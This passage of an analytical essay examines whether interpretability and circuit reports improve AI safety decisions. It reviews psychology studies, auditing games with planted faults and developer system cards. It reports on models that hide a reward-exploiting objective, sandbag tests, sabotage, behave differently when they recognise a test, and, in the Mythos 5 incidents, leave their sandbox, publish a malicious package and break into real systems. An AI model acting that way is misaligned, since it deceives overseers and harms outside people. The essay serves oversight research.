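A circuit report may also persuade people because it sounds scientific. The best-known evidence for this kind of effect comes from a 2008 study by the psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes that study and partly replicates it.

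Participants in the 2008 study read about psychological findings, such as people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact that they know themselves. They then rated an explanation of each finding. Good explanations gave a reason, for example that people find it hard to take someone else's point of view, while bad ones only restated the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the explanation. This irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts, who rated good explanations lower when they included it.

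Väth and colleagues repeated the test online with 430 people, from those without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Again, irrelevant neuroscience mainly impressed people with less expertise. According to their statistical model, it roughly doubled the odds of a higher rating among people whose highest qualification was a high-school diploma, and reduced the odds by about 40% among neuroscience postdocs and professors. Unlike the original study, this one did not find that the irrelevant neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones.

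Readers barely distinguished good explanations from bad ones, a more basic result that may matter more for safety reports. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations received an average rating of 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. Some experts gave high ratings to explanations that explained nothing.

Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found that the effect was mild. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that people also preferred longer explanations, and that length and neuroscience each contributed separately to an explanation's appeal.

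Brain images seem to matter less than many people assumed. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports ten replications with nearly 2,000 people, in which adding a brain image had little or no effect. The 2008 findings also led researchers to test how neuroscience affects legal judgments, as the review *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* describes. Neuroscience has affected mock jurors' verdicts less than it has affected how satisfying people find an explanation.

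In a 2016 study, people preferred explanations that included irrelevant details from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological event. This "reductive allure" effect is the closest parallel to how people might read a circuit report, which also explains behaviour in terms of smaller parts. But Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce the effect in three preregistered experiments, and suggest that it may be weaker than researchers thought or may be changing over time. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, a replication database entry, lists another failed attempt. That attempt also failed to show clearly that people prefer good explanations to bad ones, so it may have been too insensitive to detect much.

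We therefore shouldn't assume that officials will approve a model because a report contains an impressive diagram. The bail and apartment experiments are more relevant because they measured how an explanation's content influenced what people decided or would decide.

### When explanations improve decisions

Recent experiments on AI advice often measure appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people did not get better at catching errors. They overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within the margin of error. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

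An average like this can hide a serious problem for safety decisions. Suppose officials review 900 safe models and 100 unsafe ones, and at first approve 60% of the safe models and 40% of the unsafe ones. A new kind of report then raises both approval rates by 20 percentage points. Their correct decisions rise from 600 to 760, which looks like a major improvement, but they also approve 60 unsafe models instead of 40. These numbers are invented, but any report that only makes people more trusting will have this effect when most models are safe.

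Some explanations do help people catch errors. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that link a chatbot's claims about a dataset to the steps and results behind them. In one experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In another, they rated incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with code or no explanation. The paper suggests that citations worked better than code because the steps were easier to read. It also cites earlier work in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people less likely to rely on false claims.

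Unlike an ordinary written explanation, these citations give the reader something to check. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people often believe plausible written explanations without examining their accuracy or logic, and proposes showing explanations when a user's trust is too low. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reported reliance on the system was higher among people who used the AI's explanations more often and lower among those who used the underlying evidence. The link with explanations was weak, accounting for about 7% of the variation, and people who already trusted the AI may have paid more attention to what it wrote.

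These are single experiments on different tasks, and there appears to be no recent meta-analysis of them. They do suggest a way to improve safety reports. A developer who claims "this circuit controls refusals" could also show what the model wrote before and after someone switched the circuit off, including cases where the result did not fit the explanation. An official could judge some of that evidence without understanding attention heads.

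### How to test the readers of circuit reports

None of these experiments tested how regulators or auditors judge an AI model from a circuit report, and it is unclear whether anyone has. The law students come closest to the likely readers, but they read a page of rules, whereas a circuit report describes a small part of a much larger system.

A good trial would use models in which researchers have planted faults, along with similar models that have no planted fault. Analysts would write a report on each model without knowing which ones are faulty. Some faulty models would then receive clean reports, for the same reasons they might in practice. These cases matter most because they show whether a report reassures readers when it should not.

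The trial would randomly assign regulatory staff and professional auditors to read one of five kinds of file. For each model, they would decide whether to approve it, reject it or demand more tests, and estimate the probability that it has a serious fault.

| What readers receive | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Results of behavioural tests only | How well readers do without interpretability |
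| The same results and a relevant circuit report | Whether the report improves decisions |
| The same results and an accurate report on an unrelated behaviour | Whether technical detail reassures people by itself |
| The same results and a report with swapped labels | Whether readers notice that a report makes no sense |
| The same results and a relevant report that states how often the method finds known faults | Whether readers use the detection rate |

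The unrelated report could describe the circuit for sentences about Mary and John. This report serves the same purpose as the irrelevant neuroscience in the 2008 study, and the swapped labels copy the test by Kaur and colleagues. If the unrelated report raises approvals as much as the relevant one, readers are probably responding to the presence of a report and paying little attention to its content.

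The main result should be how often readers approve faulty models, reported separately from how often they approve sound ones. Asking readers how much they trust the report would not be enough. In the first apartment experiment, people expressed more confidence in a simple model with visible internals than in a larger one with hidden internals, but they followed both equally closely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) is about choosing the right measure.

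Recruitment would be difficult. Suppose a report raises the approval rate for faulty models from 40% to 55%. A trial would need about 170 readers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the 5% significance level, if each reader judges one faulty model. If each reader judges eight, and judgments by the same reader are mildly correlated (0.2), about 50 per group would be enough. The trial would also need many different models. In the experiment by Väth and colleagues, ratings varied about as much from one psychological finding to another as between good and bad explanations. A result based on two or three models could therefore easily depend on which ones the researchers picked.

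The trial should also include interpretability researchers. If the researchers reject faulty models that officials approve, a regulator could have specialists read the reports on its behalf. If the researchers approve them too, training officials to read circuit diagrams is unlikely to help, and the reports need to change.

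## Blind audits of models with planted faults

Researchers already test auditors with auditing games, in which one group trains a fault into a model and another group, which isn't told what it is, tries to find it. The faulty models are called model organisms, after the mice and flies that biologists study. Because the first group knows the fault, it can count how often the auditors are right, which nobody can do with an ordinary commercial model. These games provide the strongest evidence that interpretability can detect faults, although well-designed questioning has often found more.

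### A model that exploits its grader

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later rebuilt the game's faulty model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Their paper, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), describes how the fault works.

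Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second network that scores the chatbot's answers in place of human raters. Reward models have biases, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them instead of helping people. Marks and colleagues planted an exaggerated form of this fault in a model. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases, such as a supposed preference for answers that recommend films or use needless decimal places. They then trained it to exploit all but five of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model exploited those five too, so it seems to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model, not just a list of habits.

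*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four human teams that investigated the original model found its hidden objective. It is less clear how much interpretability contributed. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the inspection of active sparse autoencoder features, one of several techniques in the audit. Seth and Sankarapu contrast the teams that had interpretability tools with "the team denied data access", but that comparison mixes the effect of the tools with the effect of the data.

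In this game, access to the training data could help even more than access to the weights, because the documents described the biases in plain English and a team might find them with a text search. To measure what interpretability added, the organisers would have needed to compare teams that had only the tools with teams that had only the data. Even then, the effects of the two would have been hard to separate, because the original sparse autoencoder had been trained on the synthetic documents.

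The replication used a standard sparse autoencoder that had never seen those documents. It still had a feature that activated when the model exploited a bias, whether the model was recommending a film or giving a country's population in brackets. But in ordinary Llama, this feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, so its usual label would not have pointed to a hidden objective. The researchers do not know whether finding it would have helped an auditor.

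Marks and colleagues also prompted their model to describe the assistant in the third person, and 11.4% of samples revealed information about the biases. At that rate, 20 samples would include at least one such hint about 91% of the time. The same approach revealed almost nothing in the replication, so its success depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools succeeded in 13% of its attempts at the same audit. It tended to fixate on early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If a single attempt succeeds 13% of the time, four independent attempts would include at least one correct answer about 43% of the time, so the improvement may come mostly from trying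 more often.

### AuditBench adds one tool at a time

*AuditBench* better separates the contributions of different tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each copy learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, then received a weaker or stronger form of training not to confess. This produced four versions of each behaviour, for a total of 56 models.

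The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and the researchers usually gave it one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. A helper model wrote many different plain-text openings, and the target continued them outside the usual chat format. Two other black-box tools with a helper reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the helper, all three tools did about as well as chat alone, partly because the agent used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

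The five white-box tools helped much less. Two steered the model by adding a pattern to its activations, such as one associated with honesty. The other three were sparse autoencoders; the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of the model into likely next words; and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, these tools helped only when the fault was relatively easy to find.

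| How the model learned the fault | Training against confessing | Average effect of white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Across all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Honesty steering lowered the success rate the most, to 22.3%, because steered models often reported faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads. Activation oracles did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

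Individual cases show that white-box tools can find faults. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On an easier version of this fault, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools, so an auditor did not need to look inside the model to find this fault.

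A tool can also provide a good clue that the auditor fails to use. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the auditing agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may use more of these clues. A human specialist might too, so the benchmark measures how much a particular user learns from a tool, not the most that anyone could learn from it.

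### When the model's own explanation is false

Interpretability should be most valuable when a model will not explain itself honestly. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small models. Each had learned a hidden rule for making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, from one to four of ten listed facts. Some models had also learned to explain their rule correctly, others had learned to give a false rule, and the rest had no training in explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

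When the explanations were true, an agent that read them predicted 81.8% of decisions correctly. The best white-box method reached 79.4%, so there was little reason to use one. When the explanations were false, an agent that read them was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 75.0% for an agent that saw only the ten decisions. The best white-box method in this case, a form of attribution called relevance patching, reached 78.7%. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

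Zhong and colleagues found a plausible reason. The attribution scores mostly reflected which facts affected the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt.

Attribution helped the agent find the relevant facts more than it improved accuracy, which rose only slightly. For models with no training in explanation, it raised the agent's score for naming those facts from 62% to 78%, on a measure that penalises both missed facts and wrong ones. The agent still had trouble working out how the facts combined and where the cut-offs lay. For rules that used four facts, accuracy was only about 57 to 61% with every method, not much better than guessing. An auditor could correctly report which facts a model uses and still be unable to predict what it will do.

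### Probes, sparse autoencoders and false alarms

Probes have produced the highest detection rates. Seth and Sankarapu report that they catch 95 to 99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false alarm rate. The underlying study used realistic scenarios in which a model concealed something, and its AUROC scores ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, above the minimum in Seth and Sankarapu's proposed pilot. But these rates are for single responses. An auditor who checks 1,000 honest responses should expect about ten false alarms, so one alarm is weak evidence that a model is deceptive. Comparing the model's alarm rate with that of a known honest model would be more informative.

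Simple probes also did better than sparse autoencoders on practical detection tasks in Google DeepMind's 2025 results. In an interview with Robert Wiblin that July, the company's Neel Nanda discussed how sparse autoencoders had fallen short of the field's hopes while basic probes had done surprisingly well.

This comparison is a little unfair to sparse autoencoders, because a probe needs labelled examples of its target, whereas a sparse autoencoder might reveal something nobody thought to look for. Open-ended audits should suit sparse autoencoders better, but they provided little benefit on any type of model in AuditBench, which is open-ended, despite their success with AI regulation.

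Probes can also do badly when someone designs the test to be difficult. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. They classified one of the five correctly and wrongly labelled the three harmless models as sandbagging. When they were also allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly, while coin tosses would get 2.5 right on average.

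A deception probe correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many different tests. But harmless quirks that the other team had added also set off the probe, and the auditors had trouble deciding when to trust it. More generally, monitors can lose accuracy when a model is optimised against them. Taylor and colleagues had only one team of auditors, so they could not estimate a detection rate. The fault was easier to remove than to detect, as they found that training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models.

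Auditors can find some faults without interpretability. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. The audit examined only behaviour, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide from auditors. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had flagged clear examples from the other two, but these were lost among the thousands of transcripts until the researcher read the highest-scoring ones.

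### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

All these results depend on how the researchers planted the fault. To study this, Szablewski and colleagues gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to discover the quirk from the models' activations.

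Activation oracles revealed the quirk 41% of the time on average. The rate was only 11% when the researchers instead mixed the quirk into the data for one of the model's normal training stages, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. It was 16% for models that learned the quirk by imitating the answers of another model that had it. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so the gaps are probably not just due to chance.

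The best results also usually required comparing the model with a version from before the quirk was added. An auditor of a new commercial model may have an earlier version, but that version will differ in many harmless ways and could already have the fault. Szablewski and colleagues used models with about a billion parameters, and we do not know whether the same gaps would appear in much larger ones.

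This suggests that the usual planted faults are too easy to find. But planting a fault can also make a model harder to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, note that narrow training often damages a model's general abilities. They retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method, and the logit lens tended to improve most at revealing the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. They found a similar pattern in 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection. These are correlations in small models, but the damage may explain some of the logit lens's poor performance in Pando, so it is risky to treat success on planted faults as an upper limit on success with natural ones.

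The most direct test of natural behaviour is discouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched for strange behaviour that nobody had planted, mostly in responses to real users' prompts. For example, the open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's input names, "max" and "min", had apparently misled the model, since the error appeared only once in 30 attempts after the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

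An AI agent had to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. It worked either from the conversation alone or with one of three additional tools: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two target models, and this held with agents from three companies. The researchers include developers of two of the tools, so they had little reason to want this outcome.

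They suggest that planted faults are easy to notice because the faults add something to the activations that doesn't belong there. If a model has learned to hide a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active but appears nowhere in the prompt. With the random-number error, the cause was visible, but the auditor had to work out that the names "max" and "min" produced the mistake. The tools usually reported both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit statement of the connection for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

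The experiment shows that success on planted secrets does not automatically carry over to explaining ordinary mistakes. I would not conclude from it that the tools will miss natural hidden objectives. Such an objective might leave an out-of-place concept in the activations, much as a planted one does, and the experiment included only behaviours that a change of prompt could explain. It also excluded methods that intervene on the model, such as activation patching, because they come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict.

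Researchers have used interpretability tools to explain some natural faults. In one published case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined this case and three others, and found that a language model could guess each explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. The tools may still have helped their users choose among guesses, but these cases do not show that looking inside the model was necessary.

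### Putting a detection rate in the report

Even with these problems, planted faults are the best available way to estimate how often an auditor would miss a fault, and readers need that estimate before they can trust a clean report. AuditBench's best tool had a success rate of 58%. With the 10% starting risk and 1% false alarm rate used earlier, a clean report from that tool would leave a risk of about 4.5%. On the benchmark's hardest models, the average success rate across tools was 22%, which would leave a risk of about 8%.

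These figures are only illustrations, because the agent in AuditBench did not have to give a verdict. A run counted as a success if one of ten guesses was right, and every model had a planted fault. An auditor who calls every model faulty would have a perfect detection rate, so a proper test also needs models without planted faults, as in the games on sandbagging and sabotage. The auditors should not know how many of these are included.

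The test also needs to be much larger than most of these games. Treutlein and colleagues' audit caught all three saboteurs, but a procedure that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch three out of three about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a procedure catches at least 90% of faults, auditors would have to find 29 out of 29. To show that it catches at least 95%, they would have to find 59 out of 59. Four versions of the same fault should not count as four independent tests, nor should four teams examining the same model.

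Both AuditBench and Szablewski and colleagues found that the training method greatly affects how easy a fault is to find, so a single average could hide a serious weakness. A developer should report results separately for each type of fault and training method. The auditors should have the same tools and roughly the same amount of time as in the real audit. The developer should also report how well they did without interpretability, because otherwise a good detection rate might be due entirely to questioning the model.

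Suppose a developer reports that its auditors found 41 of 60 planted faults, including 9 of the 25 mixed into normal training. The auditors also raised false alarms on 1% of the clean models and found nothing in the model the developer wants to release. A reader who initially put the risk of a fault in that model at 10% could lower it to about 3% if a real fault would resemble the full set of planted faults, or to about 7% if it would resemble the 25 that were harder to find.

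## How developers have used interpretability in safety decisions

Nobody has a list of the faults in a real commercial model, so evidence about release decisions has to come mainly from developers' own documents. These include system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests; risk reports, which assess the dangers of a developer's models together; and incident investigations, which explain what happened after something went wrong. Most of the detailed cases come from Anthropic, which may not be typical. In these cases, interpretability has mostly produced warnings, and Anthropic seems to have relied mainly on other evidence for reassurance.

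### Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it gave the model 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. According to Henry's summary in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), the model misbehaved in none of them, but said it suspected a test in more than 80%.

Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns in the model's activations that might represent this suspicion of being tested. Some were as simple as the difference between its activations for a sentence introducing a fictional scenario and for one introducing a real scenario. When the researchers steered the model away from these patterns, it mentioned tests less often. With some patterns, it also misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios, although the rate was between 0 and 5% in most settings. Steering in random directions had neither effect, so the changes were probably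 not just due to disturbing the model.

Zero failures in 100 trials would normally suggest a failure rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. The steered results show why that limit can't be trusted when a model recognises the trials. But the 8 or 9% failure rate with steering is the highest of several results, so luck may have inflated it. The previous model also misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering. Anthropic's researchers thought that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles, and did not take the result as a sign of scheming.

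This is a good example of interpretability correcting a behavioural test, and it required very little understanding of the model. In a talk on the study, Nanda pointed out that subtracting one simple pattern had worked, while the field's ambitious attempts to understand models almost completely had contributed nothing useful. The finding made the score of zero less reassuring, but Anthropic still released the model. Outsiders couldn't repeat the study because they didn't have the model's weights.

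### What the Mythos 5.2 system card measures

Anthropic now looks for a model's awareness of being tested across whole audits. On 9 November 2026, it released one underlying model in two versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the forum writer cheema explains the method described in the system card. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools' readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made.

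Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the behaviour got better or worse.

That omission makes the 43% hard to use. If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises tests at random, then only the other 57% of transcripts show its normal behaviour, and the true rate of misbehaviour is about 1.75 times the measured one. That error would be tolerable for most purposes. But a model may be most likely to recognise a test in the scenarios where it is also most likely to misbehave. If the model would misbehave in 100 of 1,000 scenarios outside a test, but recognises all 100 as tests, the audit could find no misbehaviour.

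The steering method from the Sonnet 4.5 study could help distinguish these possibilities. A reader would also need to know how often the judge reports a connection that isn't there. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, the output of a natural-language autoencoder almost never included how a cause led to a behaviour, so an investigator working from similar readouts may have to supply much of that connection.

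The measurement did not stop the release, but it gives readers a reason to discount the behavioural results. A report meant only to reassure them would have left it out.

### The claim that severe misalignment is unlikely

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a much broader claim about the absence of a problem, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" (Claim 3). A misaligned model has aims or habits that conflict with what its developers intended. Claim 4 covers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

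Four narrower claims support Claim 3. Claim 3.1 relies on experience with earlier Anthropic models, Claim 3.2 on experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and Claim 3.3 on the processes that produced these particular models. Claim 3.4 is that severe misalignment is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment. Judging by the wording of the claims, only Claim 3.4 depends directly on examining the finished models, so interpretability would matter most there.

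Internal evidence probably plays a supporting role in Claim 3.4. Anthropic's discussion of the claim runs about six pages, with no separate heading for internal evidence. In the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), exploratory interpretability investigations were one of several subsections supporting a claim. In a later investigation of security incidents, Anthropic wrote that it trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, and is less certain about interpretability results. If Anthropic weighed the evidence the same way in August, the case for Claim 3.4 would be much the same without the internal evidence.

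The number of misaligned models that white-box work would catch after behavioural tests had missed them is a better measure of its contribution than the number of pages it fills in a report. As an invented example, suppose behavioural tests catch 60% of misaligned models and white-box work catches 20% of the rest, each with a 1% false alarm rate. If the initial risk of misalignment is 10%, it falls to about 4.3% when the behavioural tests find nothing, and to about 3.5% when the white-box work also finds nothing. The white-box work would then account for only about an eighth of the total reduction.

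The absence asserted in Claim 3.4 is at least easier to establish than many others, because a trait that affects most of a model's behaviour gives analysts many chances to notice it. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Getting Claim 3 right matters because, according to Claim 6, Anthropic's other safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if pervasive misalignment existed unnoticed.

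Anthropic raised its estimate of one risk in the 186-page report, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the system card for its next models, Anthropic confirmed that it now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The company attributed the change to uncertainty after its models' behaviour in several cybersecurity tests, and did not cite anything it had seen in their activations.

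### What outside reviewers could check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In March, METR (2026) examined a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which is close to what earlier sections called the detection rate. METR thought the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the results, and it noted minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

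METR also said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record was less complete than it appeared, because Anthropic discovered in August that an early version of the model had broken into outside companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in January. This was not the public version, but the case shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for months, even by the model's developer.

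In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses that section of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. After feedback from the company, the reviewers made minor changes to wording and methodology but did not change their conclusions.

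A review on these terms can show whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from its reported evidence, but not whether an activation pattern meant what Anthropic thought it meant, or whether another analysis would have looked worse. The absence of redactions in this review is reassuring, but a veto can still affect what reviewers choose to write, and readers may never hear about a review that a company blocks. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future.

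METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, shows what better access can add to an outside review. For this part of the August report, which is separate from Claim 3.4, METR received a private version and extensive non-public data, and it could disclose whether redactions affected its findings. It agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A comparable review of Claim 3.4 would let outsiders rerun the white-box analyses and add ones Anthropic hadn't chosen.

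### Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious package

Anthropic's most detailed published use of interpretability is its investigation of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems, probably all security scanners, installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

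In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. It later decided that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. It now says that the models interpreted evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly.

The investigators used a natural-language autoencoder and the template lens, or T-lens, to check whether Mythos 5's written reasoning matched its internal state. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word in a large collection of text. The autoencoder can produce made-up content, and the T-lens gives only scores for single words, so Anthropic treats a result as meaningful when both tools point to similar concepts.

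The investigators also ran several tests that did not use activations, and these gave clearer results.

| Test of Claude Mythos 5 | Uses activations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies of the model judged each piece of evidence without the earlier context | No | They judged 79% to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised real evidence in 1% of actions |
| Investigators described a question about harm as a private note | No | Admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% |
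| Investigators added signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan | No | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model left its sandbox about as often as before |
| T-lens searched for words of doubt where the model called its environment simulated | Yes | 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control |
| Autoencoder described the environment as real where the model called it simulated | Yes | 44 of 234 actions (19%) |
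| Autoencoder described the model as rationalising when it denied causing harm | Yes | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) |

The 19% would mean more if we knew how often the autoencoder describes an environment as real when it is simulated. The result is strong evidence of hidden doubt if that happens 2% of the time, but weak evidence if it happens 15% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the 4% may only reflect the autoencoder describing the text, because a model that argues that its environment is simulated and then carries on is, in a sense, "building a justification for continuing".

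A similar problem affects the results for an unreleased research model involved in another of the incidents. When asked whether it would continue if its target were certainly real, the model indicated in 225 of 300 answers that it would not attack real targets, but in 210 of those 225 it continued with its task anyway. The autoencoder gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of those 210. The investigators found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. If that comparison group was only the 15 remaining answers, there would be about a 50% chance of finding no sign in it even if rationalisation were equally common there.

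Anthropic called the interpretability results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive". The results fit the revised account, but the behavioural experiments would probably have led to it anyway. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can dispute its reading of the model's words and actions, but they can't recompute the activations from the transcript alone. Anthropic also agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

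The Mythos 5 incident is a good argument for developing better white-box monitors, because a monitor that relies on a model's explanation can be misled by it, as a human reader can. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the incident, because that reasoning would have led them to misclassify the environment as simulated. Other safeguards would have caught it, including monitors that block actions as they happen.

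### A warning that came before the release

Interpretability had already provided some warning about Mythos 5. Anthropic reported in the system card that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it knew these actions were transgressive. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarizes similar episodes involving the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, also mentions activity in features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation.

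After the incidents, however, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Both statements can be true, because the tools had identified the right kind of behaviour but not how far the model would go if an exercise accidentally gave it internet access. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its limits.

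Mythos 5's system card is therefore not a compliance ritual as defined earlier, because the white-box analysis produced an unfavourable result that it presumably would not have produced for a better-behaved model. The difficulty was deciding what the result should change. Anthropic's policy clause on interpretability does not specify what should follow an alarming finding, and in this case Anthropic released the model.

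Anthropic has since added tests aimed at these behaviours. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world, because the new scenario really was simulated and the newer models caused harm only after stating that it was.

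A separate incident allowed a stronger outside check because it happened in a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, which didn't have to depend on Anthropic to learn what Mythos 5 had done. The institute found that the model had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside the institute's independent report.

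### The Hugging Face investigations

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Those who investigated the incident may have used interpretability too little.

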